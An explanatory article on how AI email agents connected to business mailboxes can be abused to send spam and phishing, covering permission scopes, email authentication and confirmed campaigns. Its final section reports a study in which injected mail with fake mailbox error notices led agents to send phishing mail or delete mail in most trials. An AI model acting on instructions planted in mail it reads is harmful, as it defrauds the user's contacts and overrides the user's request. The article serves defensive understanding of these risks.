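# AI agents abused to send spam from legitimate business email accounts

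## How an AI agent comes to send mail as a business

An email agent is an AI model connected to a mailbox through software tools that let it search, read, draft, send or delete mail. Companies connect these agents to their employees' existing accounts, so an employee can ask in plain language for a message and the agent will write and send it. The message goes out under the employee's name and from the company's domain. Anyone who can steer the agent, or who takes over its access to the account, can therefore send spam or fraudulent mail that recipients and their mail servers have good reason to trust.

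Outsiders can steer an agent by hiding instructions in a message it will read, or by sending it a request so believable that it complies. They can also steal the credential it uses to access the mailbox. An agent can also send far too much mail without being attacked. The evidence on these routes comes from laboratory tests, which can show that a weakness exists; staged demonstrations, which can show that it exists in a product people use; and confirmed incidents, which alone show that criminals have exploited it.

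### The parts of an email agent

In an ordinary case, an accounts clerk at a small manufacturer asks the company's email agent to find last week's invoice from a supplier and tell the supplier that the payment will go out on Friday.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides the software that handles such a request into three parts. The model interprets the request, reads the mail the agent retrieves and decides on the next step, but has no direct access to the mailbox. The agent framework, such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, keeps track of what has happened so far, and turns the model's decisions into calls to other systems. The mail service, such as Microsoft 365, stores the messages and carries out the operations.

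What an agent can do depends on the tools its framework offers. Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* lists ten tools for agents working in Outlook mailboxes. Four of them send mail, whether a new message, an existing draft, a reply, or a reply to everyone on a thread. The other six search the mailbox, open a message, list sent mail, create a draft, edit a message, and delete a message. A second Microsoft product for agents has no separate tool for sending. Its documentation describes a generic "do action" tool that sends mail when the agent points it at the right address within the system, so someone skimming the list of tools would not see that the agent can send mail.

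Wu and colleagues write the information the model uses to decide what to do at step t as Cₜ = ⟨P, I, Mₜ, Ω⟩ (some subscripts are omitted here). P is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. I is the user's request, Mₜ is the mailbox content the model can see at that step, and Ω is the set of tools. From these the model infers the state of the mailbox and picks an action, either an email operation or a safe fallback such as a refusal. When the clerk's request arrives, Mₜ is empty and the model picks a search. One step later, Mₜ holds the supplier's invoice and the model picks the tool that sends a new message. The developer wrote P and the clerk wrote I, but people outside the company wrote much of Mₜ, which is where hidden instructions get in.

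According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments, in this case the supplier's address, a subject line and two sentences about Friday's payment. The application's code runs the operation and passes the result back to the model, which then requests another tool or finishes. Ordinary software therefore holds the complete message before it is sent, and a company can put a check at that point.

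### Permission to use the mailbox

Before the framework can call the mail service, it needs permission, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator grant an application limited access to an account. On Microsoft 365 it works roughly as follows. The agent's developer registers the agent with Microsoft's identity platform, which gives it an application ID. The clerk signs in and sees a screen that names the agent and the permissions, or scopes, it requests, perhaps one to read mail and one, called Mail.Send, to send it. If the clerk approves, a step called consent, the platform issues the agent a token. The agent presents this digital credential with every later request and never receives the clerk's password.

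Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics* calls this arrangement delegated access, in which the application acts on behalf of a signed-in user. The application must hold the right scope, and the user must also be allowed to perform the action, so an agent with permission to send mail for the clerk cannot use that permission to open a mailbox that is closed to the clerk. The token contains details of both the application and the user, and the mail service checks them on each call. Because it is a "bearer" token, a thief who copies it can generally use it as the agent would until it expires or someone revokes it.

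According to Microsoft's overview of permissions, users can consent for their own data, and administrators can consent for everyone in the organisation. Agents can also run with no user signed in, under a different type of permission that only an administrator can approve. In practice, sending mail often needs an administrator's approval as well as the user's. If a company has approved Anthropic's Outlook connector for Claude only for reading, one of its Microsoft administrators must approve a larger set of permissions before Claude can send anything. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* explains that a ChatGPT workspace administrator enables the actions that the organisation allows, and a Microsoft administrator grants the permissions that some of those actions require. Once an agent is allowed to send mail, the Mail.Send permission covers an advertisement to a stranger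 as well as a note to a supplier.

### From the agent's call to the inbox

The framework then uses its token to send the message the model requested through Microsoft Graph, the interface software uses to access data in Microsoft 365. Graph returns the code "202 Accepted". Microsoft's reference for the operation cautions that this code means only that the service has accepted the request. The service still has to process the request and deliver the message.

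Microsoft describes seven steps that a message sent this way goes through, and the agent takes part only in the first. Outlook writes the message into the clerk's Drafts folder and returns the code. Exchange Online, the mail system behind Outlook, then alerts its transport service, which copies the message into its own pipeline and has the original moved to Sent Items. The transport service then works out where the message must go and applies the policies that administrators have set for their tenant, the organisation's separate space in the cloud service. A policy may store a copy of the message or reject it because of its content. If no policy rejects the message, it goes on to the supplier's mail server.

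Because of this order, an agent can tell its user that a message has been sent when a company rule is about to stop it. The call to Graph also has an optional setting that leaves no copy in Sent Items, so the clerk can't rely on that folder as a record of what the agent has sent.

In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to send a message, opened the details to review the text and clicked "Allow". The email reached the journalist's work inbox seconds later. Google's Gemini, given a similar request, replied that it could not send messages directly. The approval step was a feature of ChatGPT. Microsoft's description of its mail service includes no requirement that a person review a message before an application sends it.

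The supplier receives an email from the clerk. When Claude sends mail through its Microsoft 365 connector, Anthropic adds a header that identifies the message as agent-initiated, but most mail programs hide headers of this kind. A supplier reading the message normally would have no reason to think that software wrote it.

### What the recipient's server checks

The supplier's mail server runs some checks of its own, which are necessary because SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, doesn't verify who sent a message. Each message also has two sender addresses, which can differ. Servers use the envelope address among themselves, and the recipient sees the From address. Microsoft's guide to email authentication gives an example of a message that is valid under SMTP even though its envelope address is at proseware.com and its From line shows the security department of Woodgrove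 Bank.

Three standards deal with this forgery, known as spoofing. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks that the server delivering the message is on the list. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature that ties the message to a domain and shows whether anyone altered the signed parts in transit. Neither standard compares its domain with the From address, so a criminal can register proseware.com, set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly, and pass both checks with a message that has the bank's address in the From field.

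Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) supplies the missing comparison. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, require the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to be "aligned" with the domain in the From address. If the From domain has published a DMARC record, the rule comes to this:

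DMARC pass = (SPF pass and SPF domain aligned) or (DKIM pass and DKIM domain aligned)

In strict mode, domains align only if they are identical. In relaxed mode, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, they need only belong to the same organisation, so foo.example.com aligns with news.example.com but not with foo.example.net. The criminal using proseware.com now fails the check, because both passes were for proseware.com and not for the bank's domain.

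The clerk's message passes all three checks if the manufacturer has set everything up. It leaves from Microsoft's servers, which the manufacturer's SPF record lists, and those servers sign it with the manufacturer's DKIM key. The domain is the same in the envelope, the signature and the From line. According to Microsoft's guide, many companies publish no SPF record because they do not know every service that sends mail for them. When the records are in place, every message that an agent sends through the account passes in the same way, whoever made the request, so an attacker who controls the agent does not need to forge anything.

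Herr and Levine write in the DMARC standard that a pass "does not guarantee that delivery to the recipient's inbox would be safe or desirable." A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, but the message's content is outside the standard's scope. DMARC also does not validate the part of the address before the @ sign, so a pass does not establish which of the company's mailboxes a message came from. SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate the domain, not what the sender intended or whether the sender was the clerk, the agent doing what the clerk asked, or the agent doing what a stranger asked.

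Receiving servers also look at other signals. Microsoft 365, for example, weighs the sender's reputation and history, the recipient's history, and patterns of behaviour. An unusual burst of mail from the clerk's account might well trigger such a filter. A single message to a supplier who has corresponded with the clerk for years probably would not, because the history is genuine. The sender's reputation is genuine too, but abuse damages it. DMARC reliably ties the mail to the manufacturer's domain, so a receiver that starts to distrust the mail will count that against the manufacturer.

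### Spam, phishing and business email compromise

Three overlapping terms for unwanted mail recur in this subject. Spam is unsolicited mail sent in bulk, often to advertise something. Phishing is mail that tries to trick the recipient into giving up sensitive information such as a password or bank details, commonly through a link to a fake sign-in page. Herr and Levine use the word for messages with a spoofed domain, which suits a standard against spoofing, but it ordinarily also covers phishing from real accounts. Business email compromise is fraud that exploits a business relationship. The criminal takes over or imitates the account of an executive, a colleague or a supplier, then asks for something that person might plausibly request, typically a payment.

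An abused email agent can produce all of them, though not equally well. Spam makes money through volume, and mail providers cap how much one account can send. Phishing can work with far fewer messages if the recipients trust the sender. Wu and colleagues include sending phishing mail among the four harms they examine for a hijacked agent, using controlled tests, not real incidents. Business email compromise may need only one message, if it reaches the right person and mentions the right invoice. The agent that found the supplier's invoice for the clerk could also find it for an attacker.

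### Two campaigns without hijacked agents

Two campaigns that Microsoft described in 2026 show more clearly how valuable a real account is to a criminal. Both are confirmed incidents, but neither involved a hijacked agent, so they don't show how often agents are abused.

Microsoft published the first in a blog post that Paubox, an email company, dates to 21 January. The targets were organisations in the energy sector. The attackers first sent a message from an address at a trusted organisation, which they had probably compromised, with a link that looked like a routine shared document. The link led to an "adversary-in-the-middle" attack, in which the criminal sits between the victim and the real sign-in service and steals the resulting session. The attackers used that session to enter the victim's mailbox and create a rule that deleted all incoming mail and marked it as read. They then sent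 more than 600 phishing emails to the victim's contacts, inside and outside the organisation, and to distribution lists, choosing the recipients from recent threads in the inbox.

The attackers then stayed in the mailbox and deleted bounce messages and out-of-office replies. When recipients wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine, the attackers answered, possibly to confirm that it was, and deleted the exchange. They launched another adversary-in-the-middle attack against the victim's colleagues who clicked the link. Advising staff to check an email by replying to it is useless against this, because the reply goes to the attacker.

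The campaign that Microsoft described in September was much larger. Between 3 and 5 August, its systems detected more than a million emails, 87.7 percent of them to users in the United States, which the attacker had sent through several accounts at third-party email delivery services. The attacker posed as a company's chief executive writing to its accounts payable department and requested a payment of nearly $50,000. Microsoft found no evidence that any of the companies named in the emails had been compromised, so the attacker had to create the credibility that the January attackers found ready-made. The attacker added a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow and a fake conversation between the two firms' executives below the chief executive's signature, and had registered a lookalike ServiceNow domain a few days earlier. Microsoft also saw signs that generative AI was used to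 help create the template, but said these signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced.

There were signs of forgery: the display name did not match the sender's address, the "forwarded" emails lacked the usual headers, and replies went to a domain registered on 31 July. Emails sent from a real account have none of these signs. The address is right and the earlier thread exists, though the content can still reveal the fraud.

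The August campaign sent more than 1,600 emails for every one in January's. This ratio does not measure how much more effective an email from a real account is, because Microsoft does not report how many people clicked in January or how many companies paid in August, and the first campaign sought sign-ins while the second sought money. Microsoft also does not give SPF, DKIM or DMARC results for either campaign. The comparison does show how a compromised mailbox saves attackers work. In January, it gave them a list of people who would recognise the sender, recent conversations to help choose among them, and a way to reassure those who had doubts.

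They did that work by hand, or with tools that Microsoft does not describe. An agent connected to the same mailbox already has most of the tools it would need. The Work IQ Mail list includes tools to search recent threads, email the people in them, open and answer their replies, and delete messages. It lacks a tool for only one step of the January attack, creating the inbox rule.

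## What different forms of delegated access let an agent send

An attacker who takes control of an email agent can send only from the mailboxes the agent's access covers, which may be one mailbox or every mailbox in the company, depending on how the agent was set up. The agent can act for an employee who has signed in, run under an application permission that covers many mailboxes, have its own mailbox, or use the account of the person who built it. The accounts clerk could get much the same assistant from any of these designs and might never learn which one the company chose.

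### Scopes for reading, drafting and sending

In every design, scopes determine what the agent may do once it is inside a mailbox. Microsoft and Google divide the work differently.

| What the agent may do | Microsoft Graph | Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | Mail.Read | gmail.readonly |
| Write drafts but not send | Mail.ReadWrite | No such scope |
| Write drafts and send | Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send | gmail.compose, or gmail.modify, which also allows reading |
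| Send without reading | Mail.Send | gmail.send |

Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but it "does not include permission to send mail," according to Microsoft's permissions reference. Google describes gmail.compose as permission to "manage drafts and send emails." Every Gmail scope that allows drafting also allows sending, even an add-on scope that works only while the user is interacting with the add-on.

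A company may want its agent to write drafts for employees to check and send themselves. On Microsoft 365, the company can leave out the Mail.Send permission, and the mail service will then reject any attempt by the agent to send. On Gmail, a token that lets the agent write drafts also permits sending, so the developer has to leave the sending tool out of the agent's software. That stops the model from sending, but a thief who copies the token can still send mail with other software.

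Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity. It classes gmail.readonly and gmail.compose as "restricted", its strictest category, and requires a security assessment of applications that store or transmit restricted data on servers. It classes gmail.send as "sensitive", one step lower. This ranking makes sense for protecting the mailbox owner's privacy, but it protects recipients less, because an application that can only send mail faces a lighter review than one that can only read it.

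The attackers in January's energy-sector campaign relied on an inbox rule that deleted incoming mail. Creating a filter in Gmail requires an additional scope, gmail.settings.basic, which an agent that only answers mail does not need.

### Delegated access for a signed-in user

Under delegated access, the agent sends mail from the clerk's mailbox in the clerk's name. By default, Microsoft lets users approve the delegated forms of Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send for themselves, although a tenant's policy may require an administrator's approval.

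The clerk's own rights still limit the agent, but many employees can send from more than one address. Suppose the clerk also answers mail sent to a shared accounts address. According to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*, the agent can send from that address if it holds a scope called Mail.Send.Shared and the clerk has one of two mailbox permissions in Exchange:

- **Send on Behalf.** The recipient's mail program shows that the clerk sent the message on behalf of the accounts department. Users can grant this permission over their own mailboxes, and administrators can grant it over any mailbox.
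- **Send As.** The message appears to come from the accounts department alone, with no sign of the clerk. Only an administrator can grant this permission.

If the clerk has neither permission, the service rejects the message. Send As is more useful to a fraudster because a request for payment comes from the accounts department's real address and doesn't name anyone the recipient might call.

The agent's scopes don't show which extra addresses it can use. Microsoft notes that Graph can't list the mailboxes a user has these permissions for, so an administrator has to look in Exchange. If the agent sends through the clerk's mailbox, the sent copy goes by default to the clerk's Sent Items. Colleagues who watch the shared mailbox won't see it unless an administrator has turned on a setting that always saves a copy in the shared mailbox.

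Delegated access is fairly easy to withdraw. The clerk's consent creates a record in the tenant, and deleting that record ends the agent's permission to act for the clerk without affecting the clerk's own access or anyone else's agent.

### Application permissions over many mailboxes

An agent that sorts a support queue overnight has no signed-in user to act for, but it can use an application permission, which lets software act under its own identity. The application form of Mail.Send, displayed as "Send mail as any user", lets the agent send from every mailbox in the organisation, even if it needs only one support mailbox. The recipient sees the mailbox user's name and no "on behalf of" notice. Only a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator can approve such a permission.

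Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how an administrator can limit which mailboxes an application may send from. The administrator defines a set of mailboxes, for example by group membership or an account property. They then link Exchange to the application's existing record in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and assign the application a role such as "Application Mail.Send" over that set. This feature replaces an older one called application access policies. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* calls the newer feature a simple fix for misuse of Mail.Send.

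The fix has a catch, which is that Exchange adds the new permission to whatever the application already holds in Entra:

mailboxes the agent can use = mailboxes granted in Entra ∪ mailboxes assigned in Exchange

If an administrator assigns an agent three mailboxes in Exchange but forgets to remove the original organisation-wide grant in Entra, the agent can still use every mailbox in the organisation. Microsoft's command for testing the setup ignores permissions granted in Entra, so it can report that a mailbox is out of the agent's reach when the agent can send from it.

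Changes to an application's permissions also take time to apply. Exchange caches the permissions for 30 minutes if the application makes no calls, and for up to two hours if it is active. An agent that is sending spam is active, so it may be able to continue for up to two hours after an administrator removes its role.

Google's counterpart is domain-wide delegation. A company creates a service account, which is an identity for software, and a super administrator enters the account's ID and a list of scopes in the admin console. According to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, the application can then reach all the company's users' data without asking for their consent. The scopes limit what the application can do in each account, but Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* warns that they do not limit which users it can impersonate. A service account with the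 gmail.send scope can therefore send email as any user in the company.

Google advises companies to avoid domain-wide delegation where a service account's own access or ordinary user consent would be enough. De Mello, an engineering manager at Nylas, also favors user consent because each user's consent covers one mailbox and can be revoked, while a single delegation key can be used to read every inbox. Nylas has an interest in this argument because it uses the per-user model, but De Mello's comparison matches Google's own description.

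A super administrator can delete the delegation, and applications that depend on it stop working immediately. Narrowing its scopes can take up to 24 hours. If the company has turned on multi-party approval, a second super administrator has to approve either change. This protects against a rogue or compromised administrator, but it also requires two people to be available in an emergency.

### An agent with its own mailbox

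A company can also give an agent its own email account. Microsoft's *Discover and create agentic users from Teams and M365 Agent Store* (2025) announced agents with their own directory entries, email addresses and places in the organisation chart. A supplier who gets a message from one sees the agent's name and address, but the address is on the company's domain, so the message passes the same authentication checks as an employee's mail.

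By default, an attacker who hijacks this agent can send only from the agent's own mailbox, so they don't gain the clerk's name or years of correspondence. This protection weakens over time, because suppliers who deal with the agent every week will come to trust its address too.

Microsoft gives these accounts no password and does not let them sign in as a person would. Each one is permanently tied to a single agent identity and can authenticate only with a token issued to that identity. An administrator can delete the account without any employee losing access to mail.

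An agent can get more access than anyone intended. Many companies use dynamic groups, which automatically add every account that matches a rule and give members certain licences and access. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports a test in which a rule meant to cover all member users also matched a real agent's account. An extra condition in the rule kept the agent out, but an administrator has to know to add it.

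### An agent running on its builder's credentials

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming. The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can connect a tool to it with personal credentials. Microsoft explains that the agent then authenticates to the connected service as the maker, even when someone else is using it. If an office manager builds an assistant this way and gives it a tool for sending mail, every message goes out from the office manager's mailbox, whoever asked for it.

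An agent that runs on its maker's credentials may expose only one mailbox, but everyone allowed to use the agent can send from it, so the number of exposed mailboxes is a poor guide to the risk. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes two ways the risk can increase. If the maker publishes the agent without requiring users to sign in, anyone with the link can act through the maker's account. A co-author of the agent may also be able to rewrite its instructions while it still runs on the maker's credentials. Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells software for finding such attack paths, and describes what the settings allow but reports no cases of criminals using them.

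Microsoft has begun to restrict the practice. According to a notice reposted by the IT company itelio, a control that blocks maker credentials was due for general release on 25 August 2026. It limits agents to the credentials of the person using them, but is off by default. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) lists another feature, still in development in July, that would stop makers from sharing agents that depend on unsafe identities.

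A company that wants agents to work unattended can't turn the control on everywhere. reshmee.netlify.app's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* gives the example of a holiday-planning agent that answers queries by email. No user is signed in when a query arrives, so the agent has to run on its maker's credentials. The post recommends treating these credentials like a service account's, with few privileges and regular monitoring. A maker who follows this advice would connect the agent to a dedicated account rather than a personal mailbox.

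To cut off an agent that accesses mail through its maker's connection, the company has to remove that connection or disable the agent. If it just blocks a user who misused the agent, all the other users can still use the maker's mailbox through it.

### How Entra Agent ID separates credentials from permissions

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which was still in preview in May 2026, gives agents a class of identity separate from those of people and ordinary applications. An agent can act for a signed-in user, run by itself, or have its own user account.

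An agent's setup begins with a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for every agent made from it. When a company adopts a blueprint, its tenant gets a local record called a blueprint principal. The principal creates the individual agent identities, which hold the permissions. Graeber explains in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* that only the blueprint authenticates with supplied credentials. To do any work, the software first uses the blueprint's credential to get an exchange token for one agent identity. That identity then presents the token to Entra and receives an access token for the mail service.

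This arrangement lets a company give two agents different permissions without managing a secret for each. But Compass Security, which tested the system in 2026, points out that someone who obtains a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent identity under it.

An administrator can grant Mail.Send directly to an agent identity, or grant it once to the blueprint principal and let the agents inherit it. Agents inherit the permission only if an administrator has consented to it and the blueprint either lists it as inheritable or allows all permissions for that service. Compass Security found that inherited permissions do not show up when an administrator looks at the agent identity, so someone who checks only there could wrongly conclude that an agent cannot send mail. Inheritance also works when another company controls the blueprint, so attackers could use blueprints for consent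 phishing.

### Acting on behalf of a user

An agent that works for the clerk has to show Entra both who the clerk is and which agent is asking. In the flow that Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes, the clerk signs in to an ordinary application, such as a chat window, which passes the clerk's token to the blueprint. The blueprint uses its own credential to get an exchange token for the agent identity. The agent identity then sends both tokens to Entra, which checks that they belong together and issues a third token for the mail service. As with any delegated access, the agent gets only what both parties are allowed:

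what the agent can do = the agent's delegated permissions ∩ the user's own rights

For example, the agent can send from the shared accounts address only if it has Mail.Send.Shared and the clerk has Send As or Send on Behalf permission. A thief who steals the blueprint's credential but no user's token can't complete this exchange, but the same credential would be enough to run an agent that works without a user.

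The clerk has less control over the permissions of an agent identity than over ordinary delegated access. Agent identities can't show a consent screen, so an administrator must approve their permissions in advance, and the clerk may never see a list of what the agent can do.

Microsoft's flow is its own version of token exchange, which RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines for OAuth. A client submits a token that represents the user and, optionally, another that represents the party acting for the user, and receives a new token. The standard allows both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the clerk, so the service that receives it can't tell the agent from the clerk. Under delegation, the token still names the clerk as its subject but also has an "act" field, short for actor, that names the agent. If one agent passes the job to another,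 nested "act" fields can record the chain, although a service should base its decision only on the user and the current actor.

Identra's *What is the OAuth on-behalf-of flow for AI agents?* notes that "on-behalf-of" is both a general description and the name of Microsoft's implementation. Microsoft's flow for agents uses a different type of OAuth request from the one that RFC 8693 defines, so software written for one will not automatically work with the other. In both cases, the token records who acted and the mail service can check it, but the supplier who receives the email never sees the token.

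### Which permissions Microsoft blocks for agents

Microsoft refuses to grant agent identities some permissions it considers too dangerous, even if an administrator approves. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, or about 91 percent.

Compass Security does not list all 97 blocked permissions and mentions no mail permission among them. Microsoft's own list of the Graph permissions it blocks for agents includes permissions to read calendars, chats, files and Teams channel messages, in at least some of their forms. It includes no mail permissions, so Mail.Send is absent both for one user and for the whole organisation. Mail.Send was therefore almost certainly not among the 97, although only a direct attempt to assign it would confirm this.

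The application form of Mail.Send reaches every user in the tenant, yet it is not on Microsoft's published list of blocked permissions. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's stated policy. According to its guide to authorisation for agents, Microsoft blocks privileges that reach beyond a single user or involve administrative control, and agents cannot have "tenant-wide write or control." An administrator still has to approve Mail.Send, so the safeguard is the administrator's judgement.

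Compass Security found a similar gap in Entra, which blocked the permission Application.ReadWrite.All but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All. Both let an agent add credentials to other applications. Entra also let agents hold the Exchange Administrator role, and an administrator with that role can assign mail permissions to applications. An agent with the role but without Mail.Send might therefore be able to arrange access to send mail another way, though Compass Security did not test this. The research lasted about two weeks, while the product was changing quickly, and did not cover Conditional Access, the Entra feature companies use to restrict sign-ins based on risk and other factors.

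### The same assistant in a firm of 100 people

Suppose the manufacturer has 100 employees, each with a mailbox, and a shared accounts address that the clerk is allowed to send from. The firm wants one assistant to answer suppliers' questions about invoices. The table shows the most an attacker could do with the assistant's access under each design, assuming that only the clerk has connected it in the delegated versions.

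| Design | Name on the mail | Mailboxes the attacker could send from | How the firm ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access with Mail.Send | The clerk | 1 | Delete the clerk's grant |
| Delegated access with Mail.Send.Shared | The clerk or the accounts department | 2 | Delete the clerk's grant |
| Application permission, no limit | Any employee | All 100 employees' | Remove the grant in Entra |
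| Application permission limited to three mailboxes | Any of the three users | 3, or all 100 if the old Entra grant remains | Remove the Exchange role, which takes up to two hours, and any Entra grant |
| Google domain-wide delegation | Any employee | All 100 employees' | Delete the delegation |
| Agent's own mailbox | The agent | 1, not an employee's | Delete the agent's account |
| Builder's credentials | The office manager | 1 | Remove the manager's connection |

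An attacker will not always reach these figures. Someone who hijacks the assistant with a message can use only the tools its developer provided. If the developer gave the assistant an application permission but wrote its sending tool to always use the accounts mailbox, the hijacker could send only from that mailbox. A thief who stole the application's credential could bypass the tool and send from all 100 mailboxes.

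Delegated access limits the damage from a hijacked agent much more than the damage from a breach at the company that runs the agent. If all 100 employees connect the assistant, a hidden instruction in the clerk's mail still gives an attacker access to only the clerk's mailbox, because the agent uses the clerk's token when it reads the message. But an attacker who breaks into the server where the assistant's operator keeps everyone's tokens may get all 100, so the number of mailboxes at risk can rise as more people use the assistant.

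Giving the assistant its own mailbox looks like the safest choice for this job. It can answer questions about invoices without impersonating the clerk, and the firm can delete its account without interrupting anyone's work. Delegated access suits an assistant that has to work through the clerk's existing mail. An application permission without a mailbox limit is hard to justify in either case, since it exposes 99 mailboxes that the assistant has no reason to use.

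### Recipient, volume and purpose

Even the narrowest of these designs limits only where mail comes from. Microsoft names its Graph permissions by resource, operation and sometimes constraint. The constraints in its overview of permissions, such as All, Shared, Selected and OwnedBy, concern which data or objects an application may reach. No form of Mail.Send restricts an application to writing to existing suppliers, sending at most 20 messages a day or answering questions about invoices. Google's gmail.send, described as "Send email on your behalf," is just as broad.

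Limiting the agent to the clerk's own rights doesn't help either, because the clerk can write to any address. Identra makes the same point about purpose, noting that a valid token does not express the task the agent is supposed to perform. A company that wants to restrict recipients or require approval has to do so in the agent's software or in the mail system's rules. An agent with only Mail.Send for the mailbox compromised in January's campaign would have had permission to send all of the attackers' phishing emails.

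## Hidden instructions in incoming mail

The simplest way for an outsider to reach an email agent is to send it an email. Suppose a stranger writes to the accounts clerk and includes a paragraph telling any AI system that reads the message to send a payment link to the clerk's contacts. When the clerk asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail, the agent opens the stranger's message with the others. The model may then report the paragraph to the clerk or follow it as an instruction.

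In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts on them. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address but can't tamper with the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's software or the mail service. If the agent follows the instructions, it sends phishing mail from the victim's account without the attacker stealing a password or token, and that mail passes the same authentication checks as the victim's own messages.

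### How the model can mistake mail for instructions

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to the way agents assemble the text their models read. Traditional software strictly separates code from data, so a mail program can display a message about deleting files without deleting any. An agent's context has no such enforced boundary. The developer's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as text, and the model has to determine which parts to follow.

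Wu and colleagues' notation helps to show where the attacker gets in. From the developer's rules P, the user's request I, the visible mail Mₜ and the tools Ω, which together make up the context Cₜ, the model first infers what condition the mailbox is in, for example whether a message has failed to send. It then chooses an action in the light of that condition:

Eₜ = Φ(Cₜ)

aₜ = π(P, I, Mₜ, Eₜ, Ω)

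E is the inferred condition, and a is the chosen action. Φ and π both stand for the model's judgement. The attacker can change only Mₜ, but Mₜ feeds into both steps. A message can therefore influence the agent by telling it what to do, or by giving it a false idea of the situation and leaving it to choose the action.

### False notices about the mailbox

Older injections take the first approach. They tell the model to drop its instructions and follow new ones, which puts the attacker's text in open competition with the developer's rules, the user's request and the model's safety training. The attack that Wu and colleagues designed takes the second. It adds two pieces of text to an ordinary message:

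attacked mail = ordinary mail ⊕ false notice ⊕ rationale

The false notice imitates a mail system's error report, and the rationale presents the action the attacker wants as the normal fix. An agent would probably refuse a stranger's bare request to delete all the clerk's mail, but it may see the same deletion as a way to get mail working again if the message seems to report that the mailbox is full. An attacker who wants the agent to send phishing mail reports a delivery fault and presents the sending as a retry.

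The agent can treat the fault as an obstacle to the clerk's request, deal with it, and then carry on with the summary, so the clerk may get exactly the answer they asked for. Wu and colleagues say the root cause is a missing check. The email toolkits they examined verify that a tool call is well formed and that the agent has permission to make it, but none verifies that the mailbox is in the condition the message describes. Ordinary software could check this by querying the mail service, and Wu and colleagues built a defence based on this idea.

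### The controlled trials

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on agents they built with four frameworks: LangChain, LlamaIndex, Griptape and aiwaves-cn/agents. They ran each on six models from six companies. The attacker had four possible goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing mail, making the agent give its user a false answer, and filling or emptying the mailbox. For each model and goal, another AI model wrote five attack messages, and the researchers tried each message on all four frameworks:

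4 goals × 6 models × 5 messages × 4 frameworks = 480 trials

The researchers judged success by the actual outcome rather than the agent's report. They counted a phishing trial as a success only if an email with the phishing content arrived from the victim's account at a contact's account, which they also controlled.

The attack made the agent do what the attacker wanted in 81 of the 120 phishing trials (67.5 percent), the lowest attack success rate among the four goals. Across all four goals, it succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.5 percent).

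| Model | Phishing mail sent, of 20 trials | All four goals, of 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5 | 14 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 68 |
| GLM-4.6 | 16 | 66 |

The differences between neighbouring models in the phishing column are too small to mean much. Each score out of 20 comes from five messages that the researchers reused on four frameworks, so one unusually good or bad message could move a model's score by four points. The overall result is more reliable, since even the most resistant model sent the phishing mail half the time.

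The same agents mostly withstood cruder attacks. Wu and colleagues tried four template attacks, which either state the attacker's instruction outright or add a standard trick, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. These succeeded in 4.6 to 8.1 percent of trials. The new attack succeeded at least nine times as often, but templates are a weak standard of comparison. PAIR and TAP, two methods that use an AI model to refine an attack repeatedly before launch, succeeded in 26.0 and 33.1 percent of trials. Even without false mailbox notices, PAIR made the agents send phishing mail in 34.2 percent of trials, slightly more often than TAP and about half as often as the new attack.

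Two further results suggest that the attack's success depends mainly on the false notice. When the researchers removed the notice and kept the rationale, the overall success rate fell to 23.1 percent. When they kept the notice and removed the rationale, it fell only to 40.4 percent. In a separate comparison, they had an AI model write attacks in the style of a mail administrator, without giving it the detailed knowledge of mail systems or the structure of notice and remedy. Those attacks succeeded 22.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the version without the notice, so an official tone alone seems to produce about that success rate.

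Wu and colleagues also read the models' available reasoning from all 353 successful attacks. In every one, the model had treated the false condition as real and the attacker's action as the step needed to clear it. This fits their explanation, although a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect why it acted.

The 127 failures are informative too:

- In 48, the model doubted or ignored the notice, or took in the notice but did not accept the proposed remedy.
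- In 28, the agent refused outright or asked for confirmation or further authorisation.
- In 25, the agent did only part of what the attacker wanted, or used the wrong tool or the wrong details.
- In 14, the agent's behaviour did not meet the researchers' definition of success.
- In 12, a tool or permission was missing, or the software failed.

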